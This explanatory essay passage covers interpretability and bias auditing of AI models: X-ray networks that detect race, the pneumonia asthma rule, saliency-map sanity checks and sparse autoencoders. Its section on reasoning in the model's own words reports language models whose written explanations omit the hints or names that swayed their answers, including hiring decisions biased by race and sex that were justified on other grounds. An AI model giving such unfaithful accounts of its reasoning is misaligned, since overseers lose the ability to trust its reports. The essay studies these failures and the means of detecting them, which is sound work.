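Rudin argues that this division also weakens the incentive to look for faults, because the company that sells a score is not necessarily responsible for any single prediction. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error that costs the company nothing. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* adds that accountability requires more than handing over information, because someone must also be able to question the reasons for a decision. These arguments and examples do not show how often divided responsibility prevents people from explaining a fault.

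### What the numbers in a neural network mean

A neural network is made of layers of simple units. In a typical design, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and passes the total on if it is positive. The first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, and the last produces the prediction. The weights start at random values. During training, a computer works out how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

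The developers write the procedure for adjusting the network's weights, but nobody writes a rule such as "a bright tube between the ribs is a chest drain". If the network can recognise a drain, that ability comes from many weights acting together. ResNet-34, a common network design for analysing images, has about 21 million weights, and large language models have billions.

Developers can look up any weight, but a weight of 0.037 between two units has no meaning until they know what those units respond to. That may not be a single thing. Suppose three units respond to three features of an X-ray like this:

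| The image shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chest drain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An enlarged heart | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Signs of a portable scanner | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If an image shows several of these features, their numbers add up. A later layer can then detect the drain by calculating

(unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3) / 2

This gives 1 if there is a drain and 0 if there isn't, whatever else is in the image. But an engineer who looked only at unit 1 could not tell a drain from an enlarged heart. If the engineer deleted unit 1 to stop the network from responding to drains, that would also disrupt its detection of enlarged hearts, and unit 2 would still respond to the drain.

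The example is easy to follow because the table names the features. Engineers with a real network have the weights but no such table, and people may have no word for some of the patterns it uses. A network can also represent more features than it has units, as long as only a few of them appear in the same image. Training it again from a different random start can produce different weights with the same test score, because of underspecification.

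Engineers can therefore calculate exactly what the network will output for any image, but they cannot explain why more briefly than the calculation itself. Rudin cites the finding that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, so no one can use a list of 21 million multiplications as an explanation.

### Networks that recognise race in X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone, which most radiologists believe people cannot do. They used chest X-rays of about 209,000 patients from three US collections. The AUC for recognising Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the same collections and 0.96 to 0.98 on collections the network was not trained on, so a marker used by one hospital cannot be the main explanation. The networks also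 worked on other scans, with an AUC of about 0.9 for hand X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers then tested possible explanations. If a network recognised race from body size, for example, body size alone should predict race nearly as well as the image does.

| Information used to predict race | AUC without the image | AUC with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
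| Recorded diseases | 0.61 at most | 0.94 or more |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.65 at most | over 0.95 |

Bone density differs somewhat between groups on average, so the researchers removed the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows up. The AUC stayed at 0.94 or above, though they could not be sure they had removed all the bone. It was also 0.94 on X-rays with no recorded disease.

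One result fits this account less well. After training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75. The article does not discuss this figure. Disease may contribute more than the table suggests, or the balanced training set may have been smaller.

Damaging the images did not remove the information either. When the researchers kept only the fine detail, the networks still did well on images that the radiologists on the team could not identify as X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the predictions were better than chance. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one-ninth of an image as with the whole. But adding noise lowered the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring lowered it to 0.64–0.72.

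Gichoya and her 22 co-authors had the networks, the code and the data, so secrecy and lack of skill can't explain why they couldn't isolate the features responsible. But they had mostly tested suspected causes separately or a few at a time, and they accepted that a combination of these and other features could be part of the answer. Many weak clues can add up to a strong one: under standard assumptions (independent, normally distributed clues), about 55 clues that each give an AUC of 0.6 would together give 0.97.

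### What later studies have explained

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced nearly 299,000 X-rays to counts of how many pixels had each shade of grey, which removed all the anatomy. Using only these counts, their best model distinguished Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.77. Networks given whole images from a single type of scanner reached 0.99.

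The AUC of 0.77 probably overstates how much the shades reveal. When the researchers trained the same kinds of model on each data set separately, the best AUC for each was between 0.58 and 0.73. Black patients accounted for about 18% of the images in the largest data set and 40% in the rest, so the model trained on all the data together could improve its score by recognising where an image came from, as the pneumonia model did.

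*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that reducing the influence of differences in how technicians take the images also reduced underdiagnosis bias. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race from heart ultrasound less accurately than they predicted age and sex, and did not predict it well across hospitals. The networks seemed to rely on other characteristics that differed between the groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity even without images, from vital signs alone.

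These studies explain part of the result and suggest that it has several causes. They do not fully identify what the chest X-ray networks use, which makes the information about race hard to remove. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) tried cropping X-rays to the lungs before training networks to diagnose disease. On images from another hospital, the AUC for predicting race from these networks fell only from 0.623 to 0.593, while diagnosis stayed about as accurate.

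### Does recognising race cause the unequal errors?

Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to use race to produce different health outcomes. Their experiments did not test this, and later evidence is mixed. Everyday AI reports that MIT researchers found in 2024 that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest fairness gaps. Models that used race or sex as a shortcut would be expected to show this pattern, but the finding is only a correlation.

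*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) is a more direct test. It compared 299 chest X-ray models built on different encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into a set of numbers. None had a significant racial difference in AUC at either of two hospitals, but most had a significant racial difference in false positive rates. That difference averaged about 9 percentage points both for models whose encoders had learned from ordinary hospital data and for models whose encoders still had their random starting weights.

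False positive rates can therefore differ even if an encoder has learned nothing about race. The paper attributes the differences to applying one threshold to everyone, and the dispute over COMPAS showed how this can cause them. But even random weights pass on some information about brightness and contrast, which can differ by race, so the test does not rule out that this information contributes. A developer who removed all information about race from an encoder might still find the same gap in false positives.

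### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that tested whether models could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a less accurate system, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

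Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the doctors the team asked about the rule thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they get intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma. It also passes a test on records held back from training, because the patients with asthma in those records got intensive care too. But if the hospital uses the predictions to decide who can go home, patients with asthma will be among the first to leave, and 20% of them will die.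 The hospital needs to know how patients would fare if sent home, but the model was trained on how they fared with the care they received.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned to send them home, and no visible rule would have revealed it.

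Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients. It adds up separate contributions to a risk score:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age and cancer) + …

Each f can be drawn as a graph that a doctor can read. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which is much harder to read. The asthma graph again showed lower risk, and the researchers could correct it by setting that term to zero or redrawing the graph. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The 1990s project had missed both of these patterns.

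### The argument for readable models

Rudin argues that for decisions with serious consequences, developers should build models that people can read instead of trying to explain unreadable ones afterwards. Her main claim is that readable models are often no less accurate when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and earlier offences. On the Florida data used in the COMPAS dispute, a list of three rules learned from data had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

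The method that found these rules looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Finding the best list is a hard computing problem, but it took under a minute for these data.

Readability can also improve accuracy. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Bigger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

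Rudin proposes forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this as a burden of proof on whoever uses the opaque model, and predicts that such models would then rarely be used for these decisions. Rudin's milder alternative would require companies to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. That seems easier to defend, since it would show how much accuracy, if any, an opaque model adds in each case, without assuming the answer.

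### Where readable models fall short

The argument is weaker for images and text. A short rule about pixels would explain nothing, because the brightness of one pixel, unlike a patient's age, means nothing by itself. A list of word weights is readable, but it can miss the difference between "signs of pneumonia" and "no signs of pneumonia". Rudin accepts that deep networks have greatly improved image recognition, and argues that developers can make them partly readable without losing accuracy, for instance by making them compare a new case with known examples. Such comparisons would help show that a network relied on a chest drain. They would help less with the race result, because a doctor shown two matching patches of grey texture still wouldn't know what they had in common.

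Opaque networks can also find things that doctors have overlooked. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) cites a network that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays and could help reduce unexplained racial differences in pain. Hatherley and colleagues add that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, and that evidence of a system's reliability can help a doctor decide whether to follow it. Relying on such evidence is reasonable if it covers the patients the doctor treats, but the pneumonia networks' good test results would not have protected patients with asthma.

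*No silver bullet* points out that even short rules can be harder to interpret than they look. For example, Rudin's three rules predict no arrest for a 30-year-old woman with one earlier offence. Her age and record are enough to explain the prediction, because the rules would give the same answer for a man. Her sex and record are also enough, because the answer would be the same at any age. Few people could find such reasons in a list of 50 rules without a computer, though the paper notes that computers can find them efficiently. Models presented as graphs can also be too large to check. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting readmission to hospital had 4,456 terms, far too many for a doctor to go through.

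A readable model shows how it uses its inputs but not whether they mean what they seem to, and this is its most serious limitation. The pneumonia data listed a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, because staff had recorded normal or unmeasured rates that way. Caruana and colleagues noticed this from the odd shape of the graph, but a reader still needs to know how the hospital kept its records. Similarly, Rudin's three rules don't show the doubts about arrest records.

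A rule can also be right for one purpose and wrong for another. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the original pneumonia model is good for insurers, who want to predict what will happen under usual care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

### Did they really not know?

People responsible for a system can know that it treats people badly, and act on that knowledge, without understanding how a neural network reaches its answers. UK police leaders already had test results showing unequal false matches when they lowered the threshold again. In Robodebt, some officials knew before the scheme began that the averaging might be unlawful.

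The company behind the hospital risk score is a less clear case. It confirmed the problem in its own data after outside researchers pointed it out, so it could have checked earlier, but it may not have known. Dated test reports, complaints and internal warnings would be better evidence of what a company knew than statements it makes after a fault becomes public.

Genuine ignorance of why a system fails is also a poor reason to keep it running. The pneumonia researchers did not know what else their networks had learned, and they saw that as a reason not to use them. Since 2022, developers of medical imaging software have had good reason to expect that a network may detect a patient's race even if nobody gives it that information. Gichoya and colleagues recommend checking such models' performance by race, sex and age, which developers can do without knowing how the network recognises these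 traits.

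## Do explanation tools find the fault?

Counting a network's errors by race can show that it does worse for some patients, but not which cue in the image is responsible. Developers who can't replace the network with a readable model often look for the cue with a post hoc explanation, an account of the network's output produced afterwards by a separate method. For an X-ray, this is usually a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that mattered most. But methods define "mattered" differently, and none can distinguish a sign of disease from a shortcut.

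### What the methods calculate

A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how fast the model's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate this with a model that has only two inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here the gradient is the two weights. If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 1, the score is three times as sensitive to the first input as to the second for every patient. In a neural network the gradient changes from one image to the next, so each X-ray gets its own map.

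LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of one case, for example by greying out patches of an image or deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The sum's weights describe a simple rule that imitates the model near that case but may be useless for other cases.

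Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the payout is the difference between the model's prediction for this patient and its prediction when it has no information. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages over every possible order. Suppose an X-ray shows a lung shadow and a hospital's metal marker, and a model gives these risks of pneumonia:

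| What the model is given | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither cue | 10% |
| The shadow only | 30% |
| The marker only | 50% |
| Both | 60% |

If the shadow comes first, it adds 20 percentage points and the marker then adds 30. If the marker comes first, it adds 40 and the shadow then adds 10. The shadow's average is 15 points and the marker's is 35, which add up to the 50 points between 10% and 60%. With 20 inputs there are more than two quintillion orders, so software usually approximates the average. The software also needs a rule for what to give the model in place of a missing input, because grey pixels, black pixels and pixels from another patient can all produce different values.

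In this example the method exposes a shortcut, since the marker gets more than twice as much credit as the shadow. But the number would still be 35 if the marker were a real sign of disease, so only someone who knows that the marker has no medical meaning can recognize the shortcut.

### When the methods disagree

Now suppose the model predicts 90% if the X-ray shows the shadow, the marker or both, and 10% if it shows neither. When an X-ray shows both, fading either one slightly doesn't change the prediction, so both gradients are zero. Shapley values give each cue 40 points, because the first cue added raises the prediction by 80 points and the second adds nothing, averaged over both orders. LIME gives each about 27 points if it halves a copy's weight for every cue removed.

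All three calculations are correct, but a developer who used only the gradient might conclude that the marker had no influence, and then be surprised when the model predicted a 90% risk for a healthy patient whose X-ray had a marker.

In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they had encountered conflicts between explanation methods in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an accompanying online study, participants either settled the conflict by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle it. A company could also choose whichever method makes its model look best, and an outsider who saw only the chosen explanation would have no way to tell.

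### Does the map depend on the model?

An explanation of a model should change when the model changes. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps do. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, until nothing it had learned remained, and compared the maps from before and after.

Maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, showed no change however much of the network the researchers had randomised. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. With two further methods, the outline of a bird in a photograph was still visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the signs of the numbers behind the map no longer matched the originals. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the randomised network's map for the trained network's.

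In a second test, the researchers trained a network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of the labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for this network, as if the shape of the digit had determined the answer. The maps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a model.

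*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the pictures. If a photograph contains one object, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, because there is little else to highlight. The paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation marked the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. This is a fair criticism of using the original test to rank methods, but it doesn't help a developer whose images each show one chest, because the map can look reasonable whether or not the network has learned anything.

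Passing the check shows only that a map depends on the model. A person still has to recognise the fault in the map.

### Shortcuts that nobody has pointed out

LIME's best-known demonstration did help people recognise a fault. Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. Beforehand, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had not been warned about the snow, but it was a relatively easy fault to recognise, because snow filled the background of the pictures and everyone knows it is not part of a wolf.

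Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, set a harder test. They used hand X-rays (from which a model estimates bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To create a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as clean if it moved fewer than 10%.

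They then compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. A similarity of 1 means a perfect match. The table gives the results for images that contained the tag.

| Method | Hands: model uses tag | Hands: clean model | Dogs: model uses tag | Dogs: clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
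| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag even for clean models that ignored it, and for the dogs there was hardly any difference between clean models and those that used the tag. This may be partly because sharp black letters stand out in a map whatever the model does with them. If the researchers had reported only the first and third columns, the methods would have looked good at finding the tag. Every method struggled with the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

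Those images contained the tag, but someone who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at maps of ordinary images, which have no tag to highlight. For three of the four methods, maps of ordinary hand X-rays differed quite a lot between the clean model and the one with the shortcut, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer usually has only one model, so they can't tell that its maps differ from a clean model's.

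The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw a saliency map made with SmoothGrad, and others saw a list of the training images that most influenced the prediction. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen, such as stripes. The table gives median ratings.

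| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the model that used a shortcut. A warning without an explanation did not lower that model's rating. Explanations without a warning lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop, but only to the middle of the scale. The training images lowered the clean model's rating by just as much.

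*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less pessimistic, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes judging a method by comparing its explanations of models with and without a shortcut. This comparison can show that the explanations contain useful information, but not that a person with only one model and no warning of a shortcut would find it.

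### Doctors with a biased assistant

The people who use a model have even less time to study it than the people who test it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients unaided. For another six they saw an AI model's predictions, randomly shown with or without explanations drawn on the X-ray. Three of the six predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

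| | Change in accuracy from the unaided 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased predictions did far more harm than the ordinary ones did good. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but the confidence interval was −2.7 to 7.2, so the recovery could easily be due to chance. A modest benefit is still possible, but based on this trial, explanations like these are unlikely to undo most of the damage.

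The fault was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Perhaps clinicians who saw a bright patch on a chest X-ray assumed the model had found something in the lung beneath it. The trial used written cases instead of real patients. Staff who work with one system for months might learn to recognise its mistakes, or they might stop looking at the highlighting.

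A smaller experiment suggests that saliency maps add little even when a model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In another study in the review, 118 non-experts preferred counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the prediction to change. These did better than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those results don't show whether counterfactual explanations help people notice a bad prediction, and extra trust in a biased model would make matters worse.

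### Reasons in the model's own words

A language model can supply an explanation without any extra tool by writing out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. The written reasoning is much easier to read than a heat map, but it may not mention what determined the answer.

One way to test a model's explanations is to add a cue that may sway its answer, then check whether the explanation mentions the cue. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave language models misleading cues, for example by making (A) the right answer to every sample question in a prompt. The cues swayed the models' answers, but only one of the 426 explanations of swayed answers that the researchers read mentioned the cue. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test by adding hints to questions for newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude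 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both rates are higher than one in 426, though the tests differed, and both models still left out the hint most of the time.

An employer would particularly want to know whether a model uses race or sex as a cue. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview each applicant. They changed only the name, to suggest a Black or white applicant and a man or a woman, and compared the share of each group invited to interview. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In the simple version of the task, which earlier studies had used, the instruction seemed to work, and the racial gap was close to zero.

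The gap came back when the researchers added details that a real employer might include. One prompt named Meta as the employer and included a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash invited one racial group 6 to 9 percentage points more often than the other when they could answer only yes or no. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used an older Claude model for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

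Whenever such a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Many people would expect the opposite, and the gaps in the pymetrics hiring data ran the other way. An auditor who looked only for discrimination against Black applicants would have reported no problem. The researchers wondered whether phrases about diversity in Meta's text caused the gap, but deleting those phrases left it about the same size.

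Karvonen and Marks then searched the written reasoning from the biased conditions for any mention of race or gender, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o, and found none. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had changed with the name, in a test where Black and female applicants had a 10- to 11-point advantage. Claude never mentioned either trait in its reasoning, and justified whichever decision it made on ordinary professional grounds.

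The 63 reversals may not all have been due to race or sex. Small changes of wording can change a close decision, and swapping two names that suggest the same race might sometimes do so too. The difference in interview rates is stronger evidence. Comparing decisions revealed it, which even a careful reading of the explanations would not have done.

### Changing what the model represents

If instructions don't remove the bias, developers with access to a model's internals can try to remove the information the bias depends on. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks fed the model invented texts about people of different races and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction in the space of activations, and a new résumé's position along it roughly indicates which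 group the text suggests. They did the same for sex.

While the model is reading a résumé, the method moves its position along each direction to the midpoint between the groups:

new activations = old activations − (position − midpoint) × direction

If texts suggesting one race average 3 along the direction and texts suggesting the other average 7, every résumé's value is set to 5. The rest of its activations stay the same.

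In four open models, this reduced gaps of up to 11 points, usually to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumés had no telling names but mentioned an alumni group at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory. Removing names from applications would not have helped in those cases. As a side effect, two of the models lost less than half a percentage point on a general knowledge test. The two Gemma 3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points, and the larger loss might matter to an employer.

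This is the most encouraging result in this area, but the researchers chose race and sex because they already suspected them, and they needed texts labelled by race and sex to find the directions. The method would not have revealed a bias against applicants with employment gaps unless someone had thought to look for one. Also, an employer that rents a commercial model usually can't edit its activations, and the researchers did not edit the three commercial models.

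### Looking for features without a list

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to find a model's features without deciding beforehand what they should be. In the earlier example of three units that each respond to two features of an X-ray, an image with a chest drain and signs of a portable scanner gives the activations 1, 2, 1. An SAE learns a dictionary of patterns from many such lists of numbers, then rebuilds each list from as few patterns as it can. Here it could add two patterns, "drain" and "portable scanner", whereas describing each unit separately would take three.

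Training makes this sum as small as possible:

(activations − rebuilt activations)² + λ × total strength of the patterns used

The second term keeps the descriptions short. A dictionary can have far more patterns than the layer has units. One dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 73,728 patterns for a single layer, or 32 per unit. A person or another language model then looks at the texts that activate each pattern, or feature, and writes a label for it, such as "legal terms".

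If SAE features matched what the model uses, a developer could look through their labels for something that ought not to be there. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose team had invested heavily in SAEs, tested whether the features could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with tricks that had not appeared in training. They compared the features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the raw activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the features and the probe. The team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

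The SAE features did help the same project by showing the team that its harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. A detector could have learned to recognise the brackets instead of the harm. The researchers had not known about this, and they cleaned the data before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. They thought they could have found the problem in other ways given more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs spotted misleading correlations and poor data about as well as SAEs did, which supports that view.

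In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find the right features. They invented 3,200 features, some common and some very rare, and mixed about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers. Four SAE designs reproduced 71% of the variation in these lists, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were common. A cue that affects only a small group of people is likely to be a rare feature, so SAEs may be least reliable at finding the faults that average accuracy also hides.

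Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues followed the logic of the saliency-map checks and compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had partly random components. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how well the labels fitted the features, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output. In one version, each pattern could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction during training, so that version could still learn something. Even so, the comparison shows that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses.

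*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and traces many of the conflicting findings to differences in the studies' goals and comparisons. In one study it discusses, researchers tried to control which language a model answered in. A direction calculated from group averages, much like those in the hiring study, scored 84.5, while the SAE version scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

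The review also explains why a successful edit does not prove that an explanation is correct. Changing a feature can activate a pathway the model was not using, which changes the answer even though the feature played no part in the original decision. This applies to the college result in the hiring study, where Karvonen and Marks treat the success of their edit as the best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. It is decent evidence, but the direction they edited might also carry information about prestige or location. In either case, the edit would be worth making if it reduced the gap without otherwise harming the model's performance.

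### Suspected and unsuspected faults

Researchers disagree about which kind of fault these methods are for. After its results came out, the DeepMind team said that SAEs had so far been most useful for discovery and generating hypotheses. Marks, of the hiring study, replied that he expected only about 35% of the value of such research to come from finding problems nobody had anticipated. He saw more promise in removing a known fault when no labelled data isolates it.

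His example was a model that guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to use gender as a shortcut. A person can read through the model's SAE features and switch off those that concern gender, without needing any biographies labelled by gender. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that this made the task a less impressive demonstration, but he still thought the approach could work for cues that are harder to delete. Another participant doubted that developers would often be unable to collect the missing labels, given how much effort inspecting features takes.

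Changing a suspected cue and running the model again is usually a more direct test for a fault than any explanation. Karvonen and Marks found the hiring bias by swapping names. DeGrave and colleagues' saliency maps highlighted the side markers in their COVID-19 X-rays, but the convincing evidence came from swapping the markers and seeing the predicted odds change. Explanation tools are most useful here when the cue is hard to change by hand, or when developers want to remove its influence and have access to the model's internals.

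When nobody suspects a particular fault, a map or a list of features can suggest where to look, as with the snow and the brackets. Both were visible and obviously irrelevant. People are much less likely to notice a blurred background, or a cue that matters for one patient in a thousand. A clean-looking explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model is sound. If a map of a pneumonia model highlights only the lungs, the hospital still has to check whether the model misses more cases in some groups of patients than in others.

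## How are these faults found, and can they be repaired?

A hospital can find out whether its pneumonia model misses more cases in some groups by counting the misses in each. This method, called disaggregated evaluation, exposed the unequal errors in the police face-matching software and in the X-ray model that had learned to recognise chest drains. It works well when someone has identified the right groups and the test includes enough people from each.

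### How many groups can a test cover?

Suppose a hospital records ten yes-or-no facts about each patient, such as whether the patient smokes or has diabetes. These facts divide patients into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, groups. A test on 10,000 patients would include an average of fewer than ten people per group, and many groups would have none.

Testing a model on fifty people is not enough to measure its error rate precisely. If the model is wrong about 10% of them, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take nearly 900 people.

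A long list of groups also produces false alarms. If each of the 1,024 groups had 50 patients and the model's true error rate were 10% for every group, about 25 groups would still show an error rate of 20% or more by chance. A hospital can deal with this by retesting the worst-looking groups on new patients, since most of the chance results will fall back towards 10%. But retesting won't help if the patients the model fails share a trait that the hospital never recorded.

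### Letting a computer choose the groups

Developers can use automatic subgroup search to look for such patients without specifying what they have in common. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early method called GEORGE. Developers first train an ordinary model, for example to tell blond from dark hair. For each photograph, they take the numbers from the layer just before the prediction, and a clustering program sorts the photographs within each label into sets with similar numbers. Because the prediction depends only on these numbers, if the model does much worse on one kind of photograph, that kind must differ from the rest in its numbers, at least on average.

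On the celebrity photographs, the hair-colour model did worst on blond men. One cluster contained 90% of them, but they made up only 13% of that cluster. Clusters this mixed hide part of the problem. The model's accuracy was 59.1% on its worst cluster and 41.1% on blond men, so a developer who saw only the clusters would have noticed the fault but underestimated it.

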